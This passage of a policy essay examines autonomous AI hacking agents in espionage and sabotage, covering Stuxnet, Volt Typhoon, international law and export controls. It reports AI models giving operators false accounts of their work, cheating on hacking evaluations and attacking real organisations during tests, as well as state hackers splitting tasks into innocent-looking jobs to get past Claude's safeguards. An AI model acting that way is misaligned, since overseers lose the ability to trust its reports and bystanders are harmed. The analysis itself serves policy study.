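By 2026 Russian spies were using agents in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the group behind SolarWinds. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. They used Claude to prepare phishing sites, run commands inside victims' networks and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

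They also automated one of the most tedious parts of a long operation, replacing malware that defenders have learned to recognise. When a security product began to detect one of their implants, agents rewrote the implant until it was no longer detected. If that works reliably, defenders can no longer slow a group down for long just by identifying its tools.

The hackers did all this with Anthropic's less powerful models, and people still chose the targets and reviewed the output. The Russian operators seem to have spent most of their time adjusting their agents' instructions. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) also describes people in such operations as often acting as overseers. Google had already reported in 2025 that state-backed hackers from China, Iran and North Korea were using its Gemini model for reconnaissance, phishing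 and other parts of their work.

In President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America, released on 6 March 2026, the White House promised to adopt agentic AI quickly in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption", as Just Security quotes it. The promise does not mention espionage. Governments seldom announce plans to spy, so the omission proves little, but the strategy is much better evidence that the US wants agents to disrupt its enemies' networks than that it needs them for intelligence. The US would have to reverse this public commitment in order to sign an outright ban.

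### How close are fully autonomous agents?

The IAPS estimate that HACCAs would arrive between 2028 and 2030 came from two calculations. The later date was based on hacking tasks, and faster progress has already brought it forward to about spring 2028. The earlier date was based on programming tasks. In December 2025, the best model had a 50% success rate on programming tasks that take a person about six and a half hours, and that length was doubling roughly every seven months. A month of work is about 192 hours, nearly five doublings away, so at that pace models would reach it in late 2028.

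That calculation now looks too slow as well. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses data from the research organisation METR to estimate that the length of programming tasks that models complete 80% of the time has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If the length of tasks they complete 50% of the time grows at the same rate, five doublings take less than two years and the date moves to around September 2027.

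Some of the tests behind these calculations have since become too easy for the models. The longest task in the institute's set of short hacking problems takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though the testers limited how much text it could process. The institute has therefore built harder simulated networks, including Zero Energy. Two OpenAI models had beaten it by December, though an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed on every attempt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the newer networks, titled its December response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

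Progress has been just as fast in Irregular's tests of long attacks, in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a US Army Cyber Institute paper, cites a success rate of zero for GPT-5.2 Codex. Irregular later measured 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, in an announcement quoted by the blogger Alex Goryachev. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a model could reach this level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target after being given only a general goal. A model that met the second criterion would come close to being a HACCA. The first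 criterion is easier to meet, and the outside evidence fits it better. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra broke into browsers, phones and cloud databases but solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These tests leave out much of what espionage requires. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that no benchmark measures whether an agent can keep a long campaign secret, judge when a target is worth the risk of exposing a valuable tool, or weigh success against the chance that the victim identifies the attacker. They think this puts fully autonomous operations against sophisticated opponents out of reach for now. Their evidence on raw skill predates Astra, but the tests still have this gap. The AI Security Institute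 has also found models cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so a high score does not always mean a model did the task as intended.

The IAPS estimate therefore looks at least a year too late for breaking into networks. It may not be too late for staying hidden, which long espionage operations depend on and where Irregular saw almost no improvement from one model to the next.

### Is human approval enough?

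In the espionage campaigns that Anthropic has described, people set the goals and approved the main steps while agents did most of the rest. Approval takes little time. If a campaign needs ten decisions a day and each takes ten minutes, one officer working an eight-hour day could supervise nearly five campaigns, which is more than the earlier example required even when agents did 90% of the work. An hour's wait for an answer also usually matters little to a spy who plans to stay for a year.

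Governments also have good reasons to keep people involved. The US punished Russia for SolarWinds partly because the operation was so broad. An officer who approves each new target can keep an operation narrow. Autonomous agents may go beyond their intended targets, and some have attacked real people and organisations during tests at the AI Security Institute.

But approval can be a weak safeguard. An operator who spends two minutes reviewing an hour or more of Claude's work is mostly trusting Claude's own account of it, and in the 2025 campaign that account was sometimes false.

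Full autonomy is easiest to justify where an agent can't ask for approval, or where asking is dangerous. On an isolated network, the operators may hear nothing for weeks. On a closely watched one, a single message home could end the operation. Dotterrer and colleagues expect defenders to use agents that detect intruders and respond in real time, so an intruding agent that has to wait for a person's approval might also lose its access before the answer arrives. A state spying on a rival's weapons laboratory may care more about these cases than about all the others combined.

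Today's agents are also least suited to these cases. The strongest models are too large to carry into an isolated network, nobody could correct an agent there if it made something up, and the evidence on agents' ability to evade detection is discouraging. These problems may not last, because small models keep improving. For now, though, an agency using agents would be taking a large risk with its most sensitive targets to replace methods that already work to some extent.

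The second premise is therefore true of agents in general but much weaker for unsupervised agents. Spies already gain a lot from agents that do most of the work and would resist any ban on them. They would lose far less from a ban on unsupervised agents alone, at least until defenders become much faster. But that narrower ban would be awkward to write. In the 2025 campaign, human control consisted of a few approval steps in a program the hackers had written, and they could have removed those steps at any time.

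## What have counterproliferation operations in cyberspace achieved?

Stuxnet, the most famous program to work alone inside an isolated network, was built for sabotage more than a decade before today's AI agents. It damaged the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. It is still the best evidence that hacking can slow a weapons programme, so the counterproliferation part of the legitimate-purpose argument depends heavily on what Stuxnet achieved.

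### An alternative to bombing

A government that thinks a rival is building a nuclear weapon has few good options. It can accept a nuclear-armed rival, perhaps permanently. It can impose sanctions and negotiate, which takes years. It can bomb, which kills people and may start a war, and the target may rebuild in secret. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a hidden bomb programme.

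Sabotage by computer seems to avoid most of this. Nobody has to fly over the target, and if the operation goes well nobody dies. It can also stay secret, so the victim can choose not to retaliate without looking weak. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that President George W. Bush had wanted an option between a nuclear-armed Iran and a war, and that American officials hoped a successful operation would persuade Israel not to bomb. In February 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank that studies nuclear programmes, presented such attacks as an alternative to military strikes that most people expected to be "ineffectual or counterproductive", according to TradeArabia.

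The political scientist Jon Lindsay concludes in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyber operations are most attractive when deterrence is working. A state that fears the response to an open attack has a reason to choose a small, deniable one.

But comparing sabotage with bombing is only fair if the government would otherwise have bombed. Sabotage is easier to order than an air strike, so governments may use it when they would otherwise have kept negotiating or done nothing.

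### How Stuxnet worked

Enriching uranium raises its share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The same equipment can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and Iran has always said it wanted fuel. At its plant in Natanz, Iran fed uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin fast enough to separate the lighter uranium from the heavier. It connected them in groups of 164, called cascades.

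Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was an obsolete European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen and passed on, and it broke constantly. Iran coped by making centrifuges faster than they broke and by installing a protection system that closed valves around a failing machine so the rest could keep running. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a study by a German specialist in industrial control systems, describes how the attackers exploited both the fragile machines and the protection system.

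An early version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. This raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges and strained them. Meanwhile, the code played recorded sensor readings back to the control room, so the plant appeared to be running normally.

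A later version of Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges' motors. The IR-1 normally spins at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. Stuxnet raised that to as much as 84,600 for 15 minutes, then left the machines alone for about a month. Next, over 50 minutes, it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds, and each pass can break it. The displays probably kept showing the old speed, because the code had suspended the program that updated them.

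Langner thinks the attackers could have wrecked a large part of the plant at once but instead chose to wear it out slowly, so that Iran's engineers would blame their own machines. He estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

Stuxnet had to work without its operators because the control systems at Natanz had no internet connection. The attackers infected contractors who worked at the plant and carried the code inside on laptops and USB sticks. The code then had to identify the right equipment, time the attack and conceal itself, but its developers had made all the important decisions beforehand. Langner argues that they must have tested it on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond differently.

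Stuxnet operated on its own but, unlike an autonomous cyber agent, could not improvise. Improvisation would have helped if the attackers had misunderstood the plant, but it would also have been dangerous, because an agent that experiments with valves and motors may cause an accident.

The attackers also had no way to call Stuxnet off. Some infected computers could contact the attackers' servers, but Langner found nothing in the code that could remove Stuxnet from the controllers, the small computers that run the machinery. In August 2010 Iran blocked traffic to those servers, but the copies already inside the controllers kept running.

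Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz through contractors whose laptops infected their other clients' networks. Symantec, an American security company, counted more than 100,000 infected computers worldwide by the end of September 2010, over 60,000 of them in Iran, according to MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011). Stuxnet attacked only machinery with a specific configuration, so nearly all of these computers suffered no physical damage, though their owners still had to clean them. The spread also helped to end the operation, because a small Belarusian security company came across the code in 2010 and alerted the rest of the industry.

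Neither the US nor Israel has formally admitted responsibility, though Sanger's sources described a joint operation called Olympic Games.

### Centrifuges lost and time gained

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly count the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. In one section of the plant, 12 cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009 and only six in November. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the section's 18 cascades. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) concluded from these counts that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692.

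The speeds in Stuxnet's code point to it as the cause of the centrifuge breakdowns. One matched the IR-1's normal operating speed almost exactly, and another was close to the speed at which its rotor flies apart. But Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security could not confirm that the plant used the motor equipment Stuxnet targeted, and they considered bad manufacturing as an alternative. Langner also accepts that the breakdowns might have had another cause. Iran's then president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that enemy software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of Iran's atomic agency said the country had stopped the virus before it did any harm.

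Officials close to the IAEA told the institute that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year, or about 870 machines in a plant of that size. If Stuxnet broke all of the extra thousand, it added about as many failures as one ordinary year.

Output of low-enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were breaking. Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, used the next set of IAEA figures to argue that production had held steady. Dawn reported that the institute still called the effect "significant" in its February 2011 update. The institute thought Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme during 2010 and slowed its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

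Estimates of the total delay range from less than three months, in Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), to about two years, according to Langner. A rough calculation from the number of centrifuges gives a result close to Slayton's. Langner counted about 4,000 centrifuges operating in the summer of 2010. If Iran would otherwise have run 5,000, it lost a fifth of its capacity, and over a year at that reduced rate it would have lost about ten weeks of production.

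Even ten weeks may be an overestimate, because Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in stock and already had more machines than it was running. For Langner's estimate to be right, most of the delay must have come from something else, such as engineers looking for a fault that wasn't there and losing confidence in their own designs. That is plausible, and Langner thinks the attackers intended it, but IAEA inspectors do not record lost engineering time.

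Slayton also finds that the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. Most of the money went on skilled people, and the hardest thing to get was knowledge of how the plant behaved. Engineers share much of that knowledge without writing it down, so hackers can't steal it from a computer, and governments have to use human spies. This weakens the case for using autonomous agents for such operations, because agents would cut the cost of finding flaws and writing exploits but do much less to reduce the most expensive part of the operation.

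Slayton acknowledges that a high cost doesn't make the operation a mistake. Both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at far more than either spent on Stuxnet. Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed Slayton's research for ISSF, an academic forum on international security, thought the benefits mattered more than the cost, but was sceptical about them too. He cited forthcoming research which found that operations meant to force a government to change course by damaging its systems are rare and less useful than other kinds of pressure.

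Lindsay thinks Stuxnet's complexity shows that cyber weapons add a little to the power of strong states over weak ones. Langner, however, fears that other attackers can copy Stuxnet's techniques without its expense if they choose easier targets, such as power stations that share standard equipment, and don't care about hiding. Lewis (2012), in *In Defense of Stuxnet*, pointed out that armed forces had been using cyber attacks since the 1990s, before Stuxnet.

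Later events give some support to both Lindsay and Langner. No publicly known operation has since done comparable damage to a nuclear programme, which suggests that such operations are very hard to do well. But Iran's hackers became more aggressive. American officials said they wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, in 2012. Jason Healey, a former White House director of cyber policy, told Newsweek for *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (2026) that displays of American skill had not reduced attacks and had "emboldened those states to quickly match the U.S." Iran had other reasons to build up its hackers, so nobody can say how much of this Stuxnet caused.

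The 2015 nuclear deal removed far more centrifuges than Stuxnet had. Iran cut the number it had installed from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and accepted closer inspection. Stuxnet may have helped by buying time for the talks. The US left the deal in 2018, however, and Iran then went well beyond the agreed limits.

### North Korea's missiles

Reuters reported in 2015 that the US had also tried to attack North Korea's nuclear programme, using a related version of Stuxnet designed to activate on computers with Korean-language settings. The attempt reportedly failed because American operatives could not reach the machines that ran the programme. North Korea was more isolated than Iran and used fewer outside contractors.

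In March 2017 the *New York Times* reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korean missiles, hoping to spoil tests before launch or in the first seconds of flight. Many tests failed over the next few years, including seven of the eight tests of the Musudan, a medium-range missile, in 2016.

The US has never confirmed that it caused any of these failures, and the newspaper's reporters could not establish that it did. A missile that had never flown before 2016 might well fail seven times out of eight without sabotage, especially if its makers rushed the tests. A saboteur could also have tampered with parts before they reached North Korea, which would not be a cyber operation. General Rob Magowan, who commands Britain's cyber forces, confirmed in November 2026 that Britain conducts offensive cyber operations against North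 Korea and three other states, but Newsweek reported no claim about missiles.

Even if the sabotage was real, it did not delay North Korea for long. The country changed to a different engine and in July 2017 successfully tested a missile that could reach parts of the US.

The lack of evidence makes it hard to judge counterproliferation by its results. Governments keep successful sabotage secret, so the public record probably leaves out some successes. The same secrecy lets officials hint at successes that never happened, and lets governments claim a legitimate purpose without showing that their tools serve it.

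### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Esfahan. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the raid involved 14 bunker-busting bombs and 125 aircraft, including seven stealth bombers. US Cyber Command supported the raid. DefenseScoop's sources explained how it might have helped, but they had no inside knowledge of the operation. The Record reported that the command had disrupted Iranian missile defences.

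By then, hacking had become a way to help bombers get through. The sabotage may have postponed the air strike it was meant to replace, but it did not prevent it. Estimates of how much delay the bombing caused covered almost the same range as those for Stuxnet. An early American intelligence assessment put the setback at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years.

When the US and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave cyber operations an unusual amount of public credit. He said that space and cyber operations had "effectively disrupted communications and sensor networks", according to Lawfare. *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that he described Cyber Command as one of the first to act and said it remained active during the first 57 hours.

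Caine did not say which systems his forces had reached or how long the disruption lasted. A former operator told Breaking Defense (2026) that cyber operations were unlikely to have disrupted Iran's air defences and early warning. The US had probably used up much of its access in earlier operations, and the 2025 strikes had already left the defences in poor condition. Iran's internet also went down, but *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes that largely to the Iranian government, which had been restricting access since protests in January.

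All of this was support for a war rather than quiet sabotage of a weapons programme, and governments would want such support even without a theory of counterproliferation.

Sabotage can also provoke the target. In April 2021 a blackout damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Early Israeli reports called it a cyberattack, but later accounts described an explosion that cut the power. Iran blamed Israel and, two days after the blackout, announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much closer to the roughly 90% used in weapons than anything it had produced before.

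### Criminal hackers and rival AI projects

The "illicit" cyber programmes that Ee and colleagues count as targets for counterproliferation could be anything from a criminal gang's servers to a foreign army's hacking unit.

Governments already attack criminal infrastructure. In 2020 US Cyber Command disrupted TrickBot, a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver ransomware, by sending the computers instructions that cut them off from their controllers. Few people objected, because the criminals were breaking the law almost everywhere. The criminals were operating again within weeks. Repeated disruption like this might be the best use for an autonomous agent, since it involves a lot of tedious work and little physical danger.

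A foreign state's hacking unit is much harder to call illicit. If every state has a right to develop offensive cyber capabilities, as Britain maintains, then Iran has as much right to a hacking unit as Britain does, although either could use one unlawfully. Adding "cyber programmes" to counterproliferation applies a word that people associate with nuclear weapons to ordinary military rivalry.

Counterproliferation may also extend to advanced AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will sabotage rivals' most ambitious AI projects. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. They reason that a state that built it first might dominate everyone else or lose control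 of it. Rivals would find either outcome intolerable and could damage the project more easily than overtake it.

Each state would therefore expect an attempt at dominance to fail, and might not make one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its escalation ladder begins with spying, moves to covert cyber attacks that spoil the training of an AI system, then to open attacks on power supplies or cooling, and finally to bombing data centres. The paper argues that states would behave roughly this way anyway. To make the situation more stable, it suggests measures such as building data centres away from cities and making sure that every state understands the ladder.

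The proposal is attractive partly because it reduces the incentive to race. A large AI project is also in some ways an easier target than Natanz, because it needs enormous amounts of electricity, runs on standard chips, and could be sabotaged using information found largely in documents and code.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that the proposal has an observability problem. Rivals have to know how close a project is to the danger point, and they cannot learn this by counting chips, because a better training method may matter more than a larger data centre. A state that misjudges its rival's progress may attack needlessly or too late. Defenders reply that thousands of people work on such projects and that spies can learn a good deal from them. Spies do seem able to learn of a project's existence and size, but even the people working on it may not know when it will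 reach a dangerous level.

The nuclear analogy is also weak because sabotage has to come before the danger has appeared, when delay is dangerous and the evidence is weakest. Under mutual assured destruction, each side responds to a nuclear launch, which is fairly unmistakable, and the arrangement works if neither side ever acts. Hardware also fails on its own. Iran spent months unsure whether its centrifuges were breaking naturally, and an AI company whose training run collapsed during a crisis might blame a foreign attack that never took place.

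Stuxnet is discouraging for the proposal too. It destroyed centrifuges, but Iran knew how to make more. Similarly, a company that lost one training run to sabotage would still have its researchers, its methods and probably a recent saved copy of the model. To stop the project, the attacker would have to keep sabotaging it while the company was on the lookout for further attacks.

### When is sabotage a use of force?

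A state that commits sabotage cannot rely on the tolerance that states show towards spying, because sabotage deliberately causes harm. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Harold Koh, the US State Department's top lawyer, said in 2012 that a cyber attack is a use of force if it causes the kind of physical damage that a bomb would. Stuxnet appears to meet that test, since it broke perhaps a thousand machines. The first Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, reports that its experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack, the more serious category that gives the victim a right to defend itself with force.

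It is less clear whether sabotage that causes no physical damage counts as force. An attacker could, for instance, make a company's AI model worse by corrupting its training data. Many states would hesitate to call that force, though France has said that an operation without physical effects might qualify. The sabotage could still be unlawful in other ways. Even under the narrow British theory, it might be an unlawful intervention if, for example, it coerced a state over its own technology policy.

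A government that has used force needs one of the exceptions. It is difficult to claim self-defence against a weapon that does not exist yet. The traditional standard for acting before an attack requires a need that is instant and overwhelming. It comes from an 1837 dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed. Some governments, particularly the US, have claimed a broader right to act when the threat is a nuclear weapon. The stakes give that argument some weight, but a rule that permits attacks on possible future threats would permit many attacks.

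Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its inspection commitments, it reports the matter to the Security Council, which decides what to do. No provision of the treaty authorizes sabotage against a member that breaks it.

In December 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions. It acted under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers measures short of armed force. Its first sanctions resolution against North Korea that year used the same article. The Council uses different language when it permits force, as in 1990, when it let states use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. It could authorise a cyber operation, but nobody has pointed to a resolution that did so for Stuxnet.

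A government might instead call its sabotage a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise unlawful act in response to another state's earlier breach of international law. Countermeasures may not involve force, their purpose must be to get the other state to obey the law again, and the state taking them should normally ask for compliance first. It is disputed whether a state that has not been specially injured can take them. Secret sabotage fits these conditions very badly. Stuxnet's developers tried to make Iran think its machines were faulty, and Iran could hardly comply with a demand it didn't know about.

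Stuxnet had few legal consequences. Iran played down the damage and did not publicly treat the operation as an armed attack. Other governments did not react strongly, whereas in 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Osirak. Governments may get away with secret sabotage more easily because the victim often prefers not to discuss it, but that does not make the sabotage lawful.

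### Who decides that a programme is illicit?

The Iranian case had unusually good international support. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection commitments in 2005, and the Security Council had ordered it to stop enriching. But Iran argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees its members peaceful nuclear energy, and American intelligence agencies reported in November 2007 that Iran had stopped designing weapons in 2003. The enrichment was illicit because the Council had forbidden it, but it was much less certain that Iran was then trying to build a bomb.

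Governments have also made this judgement alone and got it badly wrong. In 2003 the US and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed. Outsiders are even less likely to correct such a mistake when the operation is secret, because they haven't seen the evidence and don't know there is a decision to challenge. The Security Council is an imperfect judge too, since each of its five permanent members can veto any finding against itself or a friend, and all five have nuclear weapons.

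No international body makes comparable findings about cyber programmes or AI projects, and no treaty forbids states from having them. Governments usually call a foreign hacking unit illicit because it belongs to an enemy. Iran could also call ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army project to build agents that disable an adversary's systems, illicit, and would have about as much legal authority to sabotage it.

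Ee and colleagues worry that an outright ban would prevent counterproliferation campaigns against autonomous cyber weapons programmes. But a ban would also make some of these programmes illicit. Without one, a state that wants to sabotage a rival's autonomous agents can justify it only by its own judgement that they are dangerous, and the rival can justify sabotage the same way.

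## Can a rule separate a spying tool from a weapon?

States tolerate spying much more than sabotage, so an obvious compromise would ban agents built for sabotage and allow agents built for spying. The third premise of the legitimate-purpose argument is that nobody can write a workable rule like this. That is mostly right about software, because hackers do nearly the same things whether they want to study a power grid or switch it off, until the very end of the operation.

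### An implant in an electricity company

Hackers working for a foreign government might break into a company that runs part of a power grid to learn how much electricity the grid could supply in a war and which military bases depend on it, or to be able to cut the power. The table simplifies a sequence from *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners.

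| What the hackers do | What the company can infer | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Study its staff and internet-facing equipment | Very little, since strangers scan every large company | Whether anyone has singled it out |
| Get in through a flaw in a firewall | Someone is inside | Whether they are criminals, spies or saboteurs |
| Copy the file containing every employee's scrambled password | They want the whole network | The same, since criminals do this too |
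| Stay for months without demanding money | They probably work for a government | What that government wants |
| Copy substation diagrams and the settings of relays, which cut the power when they detect a fault | They care about the physical grid | Whether they plan to study it or disrupt it |
| Log in to a computer that operates circuit breakers | They could cut the power | Whether they ever will |
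| Open the breakers | This is an attack | Whether they had planned it from the start |

A spy has reason to reach the computer that operates the breakers, because it also shows how much power is flowing and where. Some companies have separate accounts that can only view these readings. Hackers who used one would look less threatening, but they could steal a more powerful account later.

Hackers inside a power company's network can open its breakers in seconds, so the company should remove them without waiting to learn whether they came to spy or to attack. That difference matters much more to governments trying to decide whether one of them has broken a treaty.

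A single victim rarely has enough evidence to tell whether an intrusion is spying or preparation for sabotage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five government intrusions into power companies is preparation for sabotage, and that saboteurs are four times as likely as spies to take only relay settings. A company that sees this behaviour should put the chance of sabotage at 50%. A second clue of the same strength raises it to 80%, and a third to 94%, provided that the clues are independent. A government that can compare many victims can therefore reach conclusions that one company can't.

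### The same agent can follow either order

The purpose of conventional malware is sometimes clear from its code. Stuxnet contained the speeds at which Iran's centrifuges would break, so nobody who understood the code could have mistaken it for a spying tool.

An autonomous agent need not contain code specific to spying or to attack. Its operators might tell it to map a power grid and report back, or to map the grid and cut the power on a certain date. The software would be the same in both cases, so an inspector could not tell from it which order the agent had been given.

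A government could limit an agent to spying by adding software that blocks any command that would change the target's systems. The block would need exceptions, since spies often have to create accounts and delete records of their visits. The bigger problem is that the government could remove the block at any time, so rivals would have little reason to rely on it. The block could still prevent accidents and satisfy the government's own lawyers.

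Agents may also leave a clue that human hackers don't, because an agent that works alone has to carry its orders with it, perhaps in plain language. PROMPTSTEAL, the Russian program that consulted a language model in 2025, contained its requests to the model. The requests, once analysts decoded them, were for commands to collect details about the computer and copy documents, which is good evidence of spying. But careful operators could encrypt the orders or divide them into innocent-looking jobs, as the Chinese hackers did with Claude. They could also hold back an order to cut the power until they wanted it cut.

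### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. In May 2023 Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the US and Asia in a future crisis, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026). By February 2024 CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI had high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt several kinds of American infrastructure.

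They had found the group in the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam, a US territory in the Pacific with large military bases. It had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. The hackers usually got in through flaws in equipment such as firewalls, then logged in with stolen passwords and used the administrators' own tools. They rarely used malware once inside, so there was often no weapon for an inspector to examine.

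At one water utility, intruders moved between servers for nine months and reached one next to the control equipment. It held saved connections that may have let them into water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. At another organisation, they entered a control system and could have moved to a second.

The agencies gave several reasons for thinking this was pre-positioning. Many of the targets made little sense for spying, and some were small organisations that mattered mainly because they served larger ones or important locations. After stealing passwords, the hackers did very little except explore the network and come back for newer ones. They also moved towards control equipment and collected documents about it. The TSA (2024), the US transport security agency, described a strategic shift in Chinese hacking from espionage to preparing for disruption.

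The hackers' long inactivity is the strongest of this evidence, because spies would be expected to take more information. The stolen documents are weaker evidence, since a spy studying the grid would want them too. The agencies published no order to attack and no destructive code. They inferred the purpose from a pattern across many victims. The inference is persuasive, but a country could still dispute it. Even Bamber and Shelley describe Volt Typhoon as a long-running espionage campaign that others have assessed as pre-positioning.

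China disputed who was behind Volt Typhoon as well as its purpose. In April 2024 Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it a ransomware gang with no state backing and accused American agencies and companies of inventing evidence to win budgets and contracts, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. China's representative repeated the ransomware claim in UN talks that July, according to DGAP, a German foreign policy think tank. The ministry made the claim again in October in *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths* (2024).

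The claim relied partly on research by Trellix, a Western security company, about a ransomware group called Dark Power. A Trellix researcher told The Record that the Chinese report had used the company's work to support a false conclusion. The ransomware story is also implausible, because a ransomware gang makes money by demanding payment and would have little reason to stay hidden for five years without doing so.

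Chinese officials denied the hacking less firmly in private. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that they made "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" remarks about it to American officials in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans took the remarks to mean that the hacking was a response to US support for Taiwan, and concluded that China wanted to scare the US away from a war over the island. If they were right, China had a reason to let Washington know its purpose while denying the hacking in public.

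The meeting also touched on Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that broke into American phone companies and obtained senior officials' calls and messages. The US regarded Salt Typhoon as similar to its own spying, but it regarded Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation. Governments can therefore tell the two kinds of operation apart reasonably well after a long investigation, although they are more forgiving of their own. In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the US had placed potentially crippling code inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. President Trump said the story was untrue.

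Such investigations are not getting easier. In October 2026 researchers revealed that Volt Typhoon had used a constantly changing set of hijacked devices to enter hundreds of infrastructure networks (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*). *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the operation had lasted three years. The hijacked devices make it harder for a victim to identify the intruder, which it has to do before it can say much about the intruder's purpose.

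### What happened when governments tried to define hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) should require an export licence. Each country enforces the list through its own law. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the group to add "intrusion software", after the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western products to spy on dissidents (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

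The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or modify data, or change how a program runs so that it will carry out instructions from outside. The same clause therefore covers both copying a file and corrupting it. The controls apply to systems specially designed to create, deliver or command intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself.

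When the US proposed its own version of the rule in 2015, security companies and independent researchers protested. Symantec and FireEye pointed out that products that protect computers also alter how other programs run. Researchers who find a flaw often write an exploit to prove it is real, and under the American proposal they might have needed a licence to send it to someone abroad. Access Now, a digital rights group, argued that the 2013 controls were narrowly tailored to tools whose only purpose is surveillance. That was a fair point about the products that worried Britain and France, but the wording also covered a good deal of defensive work.

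The US withdrew its proposal and spent two years trying to change the text. In December 2017 the group exempted technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, and "cyber incident response", which means sharing information with those dealing with a break-in. It also exempted certain software updates that a system's owner has authorised. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) lists the new notes but no change to the definition of intrusion software. The negotiators had given up on describing harmful software more precisely and instead listed harmless reasons for sharing it.

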